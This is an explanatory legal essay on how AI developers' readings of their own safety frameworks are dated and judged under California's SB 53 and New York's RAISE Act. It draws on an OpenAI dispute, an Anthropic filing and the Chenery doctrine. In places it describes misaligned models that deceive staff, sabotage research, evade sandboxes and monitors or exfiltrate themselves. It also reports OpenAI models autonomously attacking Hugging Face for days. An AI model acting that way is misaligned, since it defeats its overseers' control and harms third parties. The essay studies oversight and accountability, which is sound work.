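# Contemporaneous and litigation-driven readings of an AI developer's safety framework

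## The duty to follow a self-written safety framework

A safety framework is a published document describing how an AI developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. California law has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks since January 1, 2026, and New York law will do the same from January 1, 2027. Frameworks contain ambiguous sentences, and a developer accused of breaking one can reply that the sentence means something other than its accuser thinks. That reading is contemporaneous if the developer held it and wrote it down when it made the disputed decision, and litigation-driven if the developer arrived at it after the accusation, when it needed a defense. Courts have long faced a similar problem with government agencies that interpret their own regulations. AI developers are a newer case, in which a private company writes a rule, applies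 it to itself and answers to the state for breaking it.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would make it much more dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model against these thresholds and attaches safeguards to each one, such as filters on the model's answers, limits on who can use it, or stronger security around the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The framework also names the people who decide whether the tests and safeguards are good enough for release, often a safety committee or senior executives. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "high" category for cybersecurity risk, and Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first to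 reach it.

Developers began writing safety frameworks voluntarily. The California Legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. SB 53 still lets developers design their own precautions, but gives public bodies the means to check them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain this choice in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong, and that the companies hold much of the expertise.

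### California: SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The term covers a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The words "comply with" turn a corporate policy into a legal obligation, but the official summary at the head of the act lists only writing, implementing and publishing, and omits compliance.

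The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

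The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects. These include how it defines and assesses thresholds, what mitigations it applies based on those assessments, how it reviews the assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes. The California Legislature set no threshold and required no particular safeguard, so a developer can choose how demanding its commitments are, but it must then keep them.

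A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that instead stretches an old, ambiguous sentence to cover a new case may get much of what an amendment would have given it, without publishing a justification.

A separate provision bars a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its implementation of its framework or its compliance with it. The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made "in good faith" and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so the exception does not protect an honest but unreasonable statement or a reasonable one that the speaker did not believe.

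The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on misleading the public. The duty to comply with the framework is in another subdivision of the act, which has no such exception. A developer that honestly and reasonably misreads its own framework therefore has a defense to a charge of misleading the public, but under the act's text it has no defense to a charge of violating the framework, unless a court decides that a violation requires some fault.

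The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe the duty. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, though a rival, a customer or an advocacy group that suspects a breach can complain. The act also protects employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation.

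### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) uses the same four verbs as California's law for the framework duty, and its ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception are substantively the same. One difference in wording affects how ambiguous a framework can be. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, whereas a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A company that publishes one framework for both states will presumably write to the New York standard, which should leave fewer gaps, although detailed rules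 create their own disputes.

Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The provisions give private parties no right to sue. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services handles registration and incident reports. It can impose some penalties itself, including $1,000 a day for a missing registration statement, but the Attorney General must sue to penalize a developer for breaking its framework.

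Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper (2026) identified it as the first to require third-party audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that any amendment had changed the California or New York provisions described here. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to three of SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, but those definitions determine which models and companies the act covers, not how to read a framework.

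### The missing rule of interpretation

Neither statute contains a rule about whose reading prevails when a framework is ambiguous, or about when the developer must have formed the reading it relies on.

Some provisions come close to settling how a framework should be read. The California Legislature directed that SB 53 "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", but that instruction applies to the act, not to a company's framework. Both acts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This definition governs the word in the statute. A developer may have used "deploy" more narrowly or broadly in its framework, and the acts don't specify which meaning then applies.

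New York could fill the gap without new legislation. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which amended the law into its final form, allows the new office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". This power is arguably broad enough for a rule on how developers must record their interpretations. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to designate federal incident-reporting standards that developers may follow instead of the state's.

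Timing matters under both statutes only through the good-faith exception. Good faith concerns what a speaker believed when speaking, so a developer cannot prove that it spoke honestly in May by citing an interpretation it first thought of in August. If it announces the new interpretation in August, it makes a new statement about compliance, whose honesty and reasonableness can also be questioned. This analysis settles only whether the developer misled people. A court would still have to determine what the framework required, with no statutory guidance on whether to defer to the developer by accepting its reading as reasonable even where the court might have read the text differently.

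### One decision, from framework to lawsuit

A hypothetical case shows when each possible reading would occur. Suppose a developer called Tarn is subject to both acts and its framework contains this sentence: "Before we deploy a Level 3 model, an outside evaluator will test the safeguards that apply to it." A Level 3 model can break into well-defended computer systems with little human help.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
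|---|---|
| January 15 | Tarn publishes the framework. |
| May 3–14 | Tarn tests a new model, which reaches Level 3. The main safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. An outside evaluator tested this filter in the autumn of 2026, on Tarn's previous model. |
| May 20 | Tarn's safety committee approves release to 200 business customers. Its memo states that the autumn test satisfies the framework. |
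| May 24 | Tarn releases the model and issues a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The card states that Tarn followed its framework. |
| June 18 | An advocacy group complains to the Attorney General that no outsider tested the filter on the new model. |
| August 2 | The Attorney General serves a subpoena. Tarn's lawyers reply that a sale to 200 customers was a "limited preview" and so was not a deployment at all. |
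| November 15 | The Attorney General sues. |

The drafting-time reading is what Tarn took the sentence to mean when it adopted the wording in January. If emails among the drafters showed that they expected a new outside test for every model, those emails would be evidence of that reading. If Tarn had rewritten the sentence in March, the relevant date would be March.

The contemporaneous reading is the one Tarn held when it made the safety decision and recorded in its May 20 memo. On that reading, a test of the filter counts regardless of which model the filter was running on. This differs from what the drafters had in mind, but the difference doesn't imply bad faith. The committee may have consisted of other people, and the drafters may never have thought about a filter that passes from one model to the next.

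The August argument about a "limited preview" is the litigation-driven reading, because Tarn first made it after an accusation had given it a motive to do so. The term is slightly misleading about the date, since the motive appeared with the complaint on June 18. A reading that Tarn first offered in late June would also count as litigation-driven, although nobody had yet sued. A litigation-driven reading can still be correct. Perhaps other passages of the framework do distinguish previews from deployments, and nobody at Tarn noticed until a lawyer read the whole document. But the argument fits poorly with the system card, a kind of report that both acts require when a developer deploys a model.

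If a court held that the sentence required a new test, Tarn could face two alleged violations, one for the release and one for the claim in the system card. The memo would help Tarn defend the claim, because it is evidence that Tarn believed what it told the public on May 24. The statutes lack the rule that would determine whether the memo also helps Tarn defend the release.

California's dispute with OpenAI in 2026 followed a comparable sequence. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state sued on November 16. The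 caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two broader laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but the state also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. It further alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, a state may have to sue before it sees how the company understood its own rules at the time.

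### Reading, reason and judgment of risk

Suppose Tarn's May 20 memo contains three sentences: "The autumn test satisfies the framework." "A new test would take six weeks, and a competitor launches in June." "The filter should work as well on this model as on the last." Only the first is a reading, a view of what the framework's words require. The second is a reason for acting, and the third is a judgment of risk.

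Different evidence would disprove Tarn's reading of the framework, its stated reason and its judgment of risk. The reading is wrong if the framework's words cannot support it. The stated reason is false if the committee acted for a different one. The judgment of risk is wrong if the filter lets dangerous requests through. Any of the three can be wrong while the others are right. The filter might work perfectly on the new model even though Tarn was in breach because it had not run a test, or Tarn might have rushed to beat a competitor and still have been right about the text. Under the wording of both acts, compliance depends on what the framework required and what the developer did. A bad motive does not create a breach, although it may make a court less willing to believe the developer's account of what it thought the words meant.

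Ordinary business records tend to mix these things or omit the reading. If the memo had contained only the words "remaining risk acceptable, release approved", Tarn would have had a record of its risk judgment but no contemporaneous reading. Any later argument it made about the meaning of "test" or "deploy" would have been new, even if every committee member had silently assumed that meaning in May.

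The line between reading and judgment also depends on how the developer words the framework. A framework might say that the company will deploy a Level 3 model only if its safety committee judges the remaining risk acceptable. That requires little more than the committee's judgment, so a dispute would mostly be about whether the committee really made one. This wording leaves less for the developer to interpret and for an Attorney General to enforce.

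## How OpenAI and Anthropic read their own frameworks in 2026

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its safety framework, and OpenAI replied that the group had misread it. They disagreed over one row of a table that OpenAI had published ten months earlier. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The policy's wording left less room for disagreement, and outside critics focused on the facts.

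### The disputed row

The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a table that matches each dangerous capability with the harm it could lead to and the safeguards OpenAI will require. A model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, the safeguards column has four entries, none of which mentions autonomy: security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and contributions to cyberdefense. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

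The condition that OpenAI later relied on is one column to the left, where OpenAI described two harms. The first is that attackers could use the model to automate and multiply existing kinds of cyberattack. The second arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defined as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. A model with both cyber capabilities and this autonomy might get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitors, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

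The condition in the harms column can reasonably be read as limiting the duty in the safeguards column. Only the second harm involves a misaligned model, so the safeguards against misalignment are presumably meant to prevent that harm, which does not arise without long-range autonomy. The framework's procedure for choosing safeguards also starts from the plausible ways a harm could occur. A separate table, on capabilities that OpenAI was still researching, gives some further support. It lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response when a model with long-range autonomy also has High capability in any tracked category. If High cybersecurity capability alone triggered the duty, that entry would add little for cybersecurity, although it would still matter for biology, where the main table requires no safeguards against misalignment.

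Two features of the framework count against OpenAI's later reading, on which the safeguards requirement doesn't apply to a model that lacks autonomy. First, the safeguards column uses the word "require" with no condition, although the drafters wrote the condition into the next column and could have repeated it. Second, an appendix lists five claims that OpenAI could make to establish that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including that the model lacks autonomous capability, with evaluations of long-range autonomy as the evidence. This makes a lack of autonomy one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI has to demonstrate it. However, OpenAI called the appendix illustrative, which weakens any argument from its structure.

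At least one outsider noticed the ambiguity when the framework came out. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post mostly critical of the company, says in its summary of the cybersecurity row that High capability "probably" triggers safeguards against misalignment. A footnote adds that they may apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". The post predates the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is good evidence that a careful reader with no stake in that dispute could find the row ambiguous, but it is not evidence of which meaning OpenAI's drafters intended.

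### The system card of February 5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is more guarded than Altman's announcement that the model had reached "high" for cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, but OpenAI regarded passing them as necessary, not sufficient, for High capability. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. Most of the safeguards described in the card deal with malicious users: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and checking the identity of people who often use the riskier functions.

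In a shorter passage on misalignment and internal deployment, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems, or that it had the long-range autonomy to succeed. OpenAI added in a closing note that it had "recently realized" that the framework's existing wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cybersecurity capability always triggers the safeguards for internal deployment. Its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are needed when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

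The reading had practical consequences because OpenAI acknowledged in the same passage that it monitored internal use asynchronously, reviewing a model's actions after they happened. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which it explains why its protections are sufficient. If the row applied, the company would have needed something more, such as proof that the model lacked autonomy or tight limits on what it could access.

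Such proof was hard to obtain. OpenAI had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it, so it relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Other results in the card were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, or 80 percent, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test that required planning and executing multi-stage attacks. When it abandoned tasks in Irregular's other tests, it had often asked for hints or given up.

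OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. The framework does not expressly require the same caution for autonomy, which was still a research category. Someone who accepts OpenAI's reading of the row could still object to treating a lack of evidence as enough, because that is a judgment about risk that the row's wording does not settle.

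### The accusation and the reply

On February 10, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The group alleged that OpenAI had released a High-risk model without the misalignment safeguards its framework called for. It also argued that OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the rules were unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

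OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, and repeated that the wording was "ambiguous". A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. The spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had shown no long-range autonomy on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this result. Those experts included the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework and recommend safeguards.

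Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous, and that OpenAI seemed to be blaming ambiguous criteria when it should have admitted that it had not followed its plan or had not updated it before the release. Stein-Perlman's footnote is evidence against the first point, because it shows that the row had puzzled at least one close reader long before OpenAI had any reason to plead ambiguity. Calvin's complaint about timing is harder to answer, because OpenAI could have changed the framework, and SB 53 would have required it only to publish the new version with a justification. OpenAI could respond that it had nothing to change if it had always intended the narrower meaning.

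A court could accept OpenAI's reading of the row and still have to address the Midas Project's argument about autonomy, because under that reading OpenAI owed the safeguards if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including the new ones on AI. It said it could not comment on any investigation, or confirm or deny that one existed, so its silence is not evidence for either side.

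### Later changes to the framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The new document defines a middle tier of cyber risk that closely follows the old definition of High capability, but it omits the disputed requirement. It treats loss of control as a separate category of risk, with tiers that OpenAI calls exploratory, except those on AI self-improvement. OpenAI's announcement (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The old row containing the disputed requirement therefore stayed in place, without the clarification that the system card had promised.

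This complicates the February accusation, because The Midas Project assumed that SB 53 obliged OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework. If that was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February, the row had legal force when GPT-5.3-Codex came out. If it was another document, the accusation would have to rest on that document's wording. In the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not argue that the law let it ignore the framework. The May document does not settle the question for later models either, because OpenAI wrote in it that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices".

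The February reading came up again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that one was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable unreleased system, and that they had reportedly operated on their own for days. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Johnston applied OpenAI's February reading to the attack, recalling that the company had excused itself then by saying its model lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston argued that the model behind the attack clearly had it, and asked where the safeguards were now.

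The attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level is to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. Johnston thought that a plain reading covered the models in the attack, but acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the standard, the company did not answer directly and promised a technical report once its review was complete. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was preparing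 another version of the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI first settled on a narrow meaning of "Critical" after the attack, it already knew of its critics' accusation when it did so.

The state sued OpenAI in November, but by early December there was no public finding on whether the release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken the law.

### Dating OpenAI's reading

| Date | What OpenAI published or said | How to classify it |
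|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | The row requiring safeguards against misalignment | The text itself, with no public record of the drafting-time reading |
| February 5, 2026 | The safeguards are needed only with long-range autonomy | A reading published with the model, before the accusation |
| February 5, 2026 | There is no evidence yet that the model has long-range autonomy | A judgment of risk published with the model |
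| By February 10, 2026 | The Midas Project misread the row | The February 5 reading, repeated after the accusation |
| By February 10, 2026 | The Safety Advisory Group confirmed the lack of autonomy | An account of an earlier judgment of risk, given after the accusation |
| May 28, 2026 | A new framework for SB 53 without the row | A new text, with no reading of the old one |

OpenAI had published the same reading with the model, so its defense of the wording in February was not litigation-driven. That does not prove that the reading guided its decision. The note describes what OpenAI had meant in April 2025, but the company wrote it after it had "recently realized" that the words could be read another way. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so the row had probably never constrained it before. A company in that position could be preparing for an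 accusation it foresees, or it could have found an honest drafting mistake, since the first real case often exposes one. By volunteering that the text was ambiguous, OpenAI also invited the scrutiny that followed, which a company intent on hiding a breach would have had reason to avoid.

The date raises a further difficulty because the row governs large-scale internal deployment, which can begin well before a public release. OpenAI wrote in the system card that its monitoring of internal use had given some indication that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment, so its staff must have been using the model before the card was finished. If they were using it on a large scale, OpenAI had already made the decision that the row governed. The note would then be contemporaneous with the public release but later than the internal rollout, and could be a post hoc rationalization of that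 rollout even though nobody had yet accused OpenAI of anything.

OpenAI's internal records could settle the matter. In the Preparedness Framework, the company committed to documenting the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decision and reasoning. If someone wrote before the internal rollout that the misalignment safeguards did not apply because the model lacked long-range autonomy, that record would show that the reading guided the decision. If the row first came up while someone was drafting the system card, the note would look more like an after-the-fact justification. The group may also have approved internal use without anyone thinking about the row, in which case OpenAI had no contemporaneous reading of it.

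OpenAI introduced the card's account of its cyber safeguards, which includes the note, as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report that had informed the group's finding. A dated copy of that report would show whether the group saw this reading before it decided. The group's papers might still be incomplete, because the framework allows OpenAI's leadership to make decisions without the group. The papers also could not prove what the company had meant in 2025. An investigator would need the drafts of the row and the drafters' comments on them to establish that.

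### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, the point at which AI speeds up the development of further AI by a specified amount. The threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected, so one condition is enough. OpenAI's table left open whether one condition was enough or both had to hold.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amended S-1 (the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public). It said it relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic therefore read the policy to mean that expectation is enough, and the policy's words plainly support that reading. The rest of the statement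 is a judgment about the pace of research. Anthropic's reading also made the threshold apply, whereas OpenAI's had the effect of turning off a safeguard, so there is less reason to suspect that Anthropic chose its reading for convenience.

The choice between the two grounds could still matter. If Anthropic had relied on an observed speed-up, outsiders would have asked when the speed-up first became large enough and whether the company should have announced it sooner. An expectation has no obvious starting date. This difference is a reason to examine the choice closely, but it is not evidence that Anthropic was trying to avoid those questions. The observed speed-up may have fallen short of the threshold, or Anthropic may have found it too hard to measure.

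Five days earlier, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had published evidence about the observed speed-up. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, also from November, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

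METR's criticism concerns Anthropic's estimate of the facts, not its reading of "observed" or "expected". A doubling on well-specified tasks does not prove that the observed speed-up had reached the threshold, because much research is hard to specify and the answer depends on how the policy measures progress. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

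Only the reading in the November filing is both public and firmly dated. It came after METR's assessment, but Anthropic was not defending itself against a charge of lawbreaking, and it had reason to be careful because investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1. The filing shows only that Anthropic held this view by November 10. If Anthropic already expected enough acceleration in August, it had met the threshold, on its own reading, by the time of the risk report that METR criticized. A dated internal record of when Anthropic's leadership first reached that conclusion, and on what forecast, would show whether it had.

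Anthropic published a document specifically for SB 53 in December 2025, which it introduced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Misreading the research threshold would breach the legal duty to follow a published framework only if the commitment is part of the framework Anthropic adopted under that law.

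## The Chenery rule: an agency is judged on the reasons it gave when it acted

A US federal court reviewing an agency's decision considers only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. If those reasons fail, the court will not uphold the decision on a better reason that the agency's lawyers found later. This is the Chenery rule, named after two Supreme Court decisions of the 1940s about a utility company whose managers had bought its shares. It is probably the closest American law comes to requiring that only contemporaneous explanations count, so anyone who wants to hold an AI developer to its decision record is likely to cite it. The rule covers reasons of every kind, but an agency's reason is often a view of what the law requires, and a mistake of that sort decided the first Chenery case.

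### The managers' shares

In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company with water, gas and electric subsidiaries in thirteen states. Under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, it needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganize, and the SEC had to decide whether a plan was "fair and equitable". Federal's managers controlled the company through its Class B common stock. Their first three plans gave holders of that stock a share in the new company, but the managers withdrew them after the SEC objected. Their fourth plan, of March 1940, cancelled the Class B stock and gave almost all of the new company to the holders of preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock for dividends.

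While these plans were before the SEC, the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares through brokers. C. T. Chenery, for whom the case is named, bought more than two-thirds of the 12,407. The managers paid about $328,000 for their shares, which would have had a book value of about $1.16 million under the fourth plan. They would have received more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. They admitted that they had bought the shares to protect their interests in the company.

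The SEC found no fraud and conceded that the managers had bought their preferred shares openly and at a fair price, but it refused to let them convert the shares as other holders could. It reasoned that managers who are reorganizing a company are fiduciaries, whom the law obliges to act in the interests of others, and so may not trade in the company's stock during the process. The managers had to surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest. The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down, mostly in cases about trustees.

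In the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that the SEC had misread those cases. Courts did not forbid directors to buy their company's stock merely because they were directors. By then the SEC's lawyers were arguing instead that managers control the timing and course of a reorganization, and that the agency's long experience in the field justified a strict ban. Frankfurter accepted that the 1935 act allowed the SEC to set a higher standard than the courts had. But the SEC had not claimed to be setting one when it issued the order, and the Court would judge the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

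An appeals court will affirm a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason, so Frankfurter had to explain why the same rule should not apply to an agency. He compared the agency to a jury. If a case depends on a fact that only a jury can find, and no jury has found it, the appeals court cannot find the fact itself. Congress had likewise left it to the SEC to judge what was fair to investors. If the justices had upheld the order on the ground of fairness, they would have been making that judgment in the SEC's place. Frankfurter treated questions of law differently, because courts decide those for themselves and will not uphold an order that rests on a legal mistake.

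Three justices dissented. Hugo Black thought the SEC's grounds were clear enough, and predicted that it could satisfy the majority by changing the form of its decision. Nine days before the decision, Frankfurter (1943) agreed in a letter to Chief Justice Harlan Stone that a general SEC rule against such purchases would have created "a totally different situation". He preferred to hint at this in the opinion, because the SEC might take a plain statement as an invitation to issue the rule.

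### The same result on new reasons

The Court sent the case back to the SEC, a step called remand. The reorganized company then asked the SEC to treat the managers' shares like everyone else's, and in February 1945 the SEC refused again. This time it relied on the 1935 act and its own experience. It reasoned that managers draft the reorganization plan, can amend it at any time, and have special opportunities to learn early what the SEC thinks of it. They also control the dividend and accounting policies that affect the share price. A manager who is buying shares therefore has a motive and the means to encourage the public to sell cheaply. The SEC did not make the outcome depend on bad intent because, it said, nobody could realistically prove whether a particular manager had done this.

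The Supreme Court upheld this second order in 1947, in a decision known as Chenery II. Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote the opinion. He restated the rule that a court reviewing a judgment "which an administrative agency alone is authorized to make" must assess it solely on the grounds the agency invoked. The agency must also state those grounds clearly enough that the court does not have to guess at them. But the SEC's first mistake did not entitle the managers to a favorable order. After the remand, the SEC had to consider the problem afresh and could reach the same result.

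Justice Robert Jackson dissented, and Frankfurter joined him. Jackson pointed out that the evidence, the legislation and the order's effect were all the same as in 1943. He mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem it had never faced. He also objected that no law or rule had forbidden the purchases when the managers made them. Murphy answered that any first case on a new point has some retroactive effect, and that courts must weigh this against the harm of a result that defeats the statute.

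The managers' victory in 1943 therefore brought them a new decision and a fuller explanation, but no profit. The Chenery rule is tolerable for agencies largely because an agency that thinks of a good reason late can still use it if it decides again.

### Counsel, affidavits and a short letter

Later cases applied the rule to explanations from several kinds of people. In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), the Interstate Commerce Commission had authorized new trucking services after a labor dispute disrupted existing ones. It had not explained why it didn't order the existing carriers to provide service instead. The Commission's lawyers offered an explanation in court, but the Supreme Court refused to consider it.

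*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) extended the refusal to officials' explanations. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a highway through a park in Memphis, which a statute allowed only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative. He made no formal findings. When opponents sued, the government defended him with affidavits prepared for the lawsuit, and the Supreme Court held that these were post hoc rationalizations and not an adequate basis for review. It sent the case back so that the trial court could examine the full record before the Secretary, and it allowed that court to question the officials if the record did not reveal their reasons. The Secretary could also write findings at that stage, but the court would have to view them critically because he wrote them after the decision.

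Two years later, in *Camp v. Pitts*, the Court allowed an agency to explain its original reason but not to add a new one. The Comptroller of the Currency had refused to charter a new bank and had given a short reason in a letter, essentially that the area did not need one. The Court held that if the letter was too brief to review, a judge could obtain a fuller explanation from the Comptroller by affidavit or testimony, but still had to judge the refusal on the reason in the letter.

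In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court applied the rule to a regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It later concluded that the automatic seatbelts would not work well and withdrew the whole requirement, without considering whether to require airbags alone. Lawyers defending the withdrawal told the Court what was wrong with an airbags-only rule. They may have been right, but the agency had not given those reasons when it acted, so the Court would not accept them from the lawyers.

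### Two memoranda on DACA

The fullest modern treatment of the rule concerns an immigration program, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created it in 2012. It let people who had come to the United States as children and lacked legal status apply for two years' protection from deportation, which also made them eligible for work permits and some federal benefits. About 700,000 people received this protection. In September 2017, Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended the program. Her only stated reason was that the Attorney General had advised her it was unlawful.

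In April 2018 a district court in Washington found Duke's explanation inadequate but gave DHS 90 days to provide a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded in June with a memorandum in which she declined to disturb Duke's decision and gave three reasons for it. She wrote that (1) the program was unlawful; (2) even if it was lawful, DHS had serious doubts about its legality and wanted to avoid legally questionable policies; and (3) DHS had policy objections, including a belief that relief for a whole class of people should come from Congress.

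In the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the district court had let DHS either elaborate on the reasons it gave in 2017 or make a new decision for any reasons it liked, as long as it followed the procedures for a new decision. Nielsen chose to elaborate when she left Duke's decision in place, so she could use only Duke's reason. The Court disregarded her policy objections because Duke had mentioned none of them.

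The legal doubts were a closer question, since doubt about a program's legality is related to a belief that it is illegal. Roberts still treated them as a separate reason, because an agency may choose to keep a program whose legality is uncertain but presumably has to act if the program is illegal. Having set the new reasons aside, the Court held that Duke's explanation was inadequate because she had not considered whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending the benefits, or considered the people who had arranged their lives around the program.

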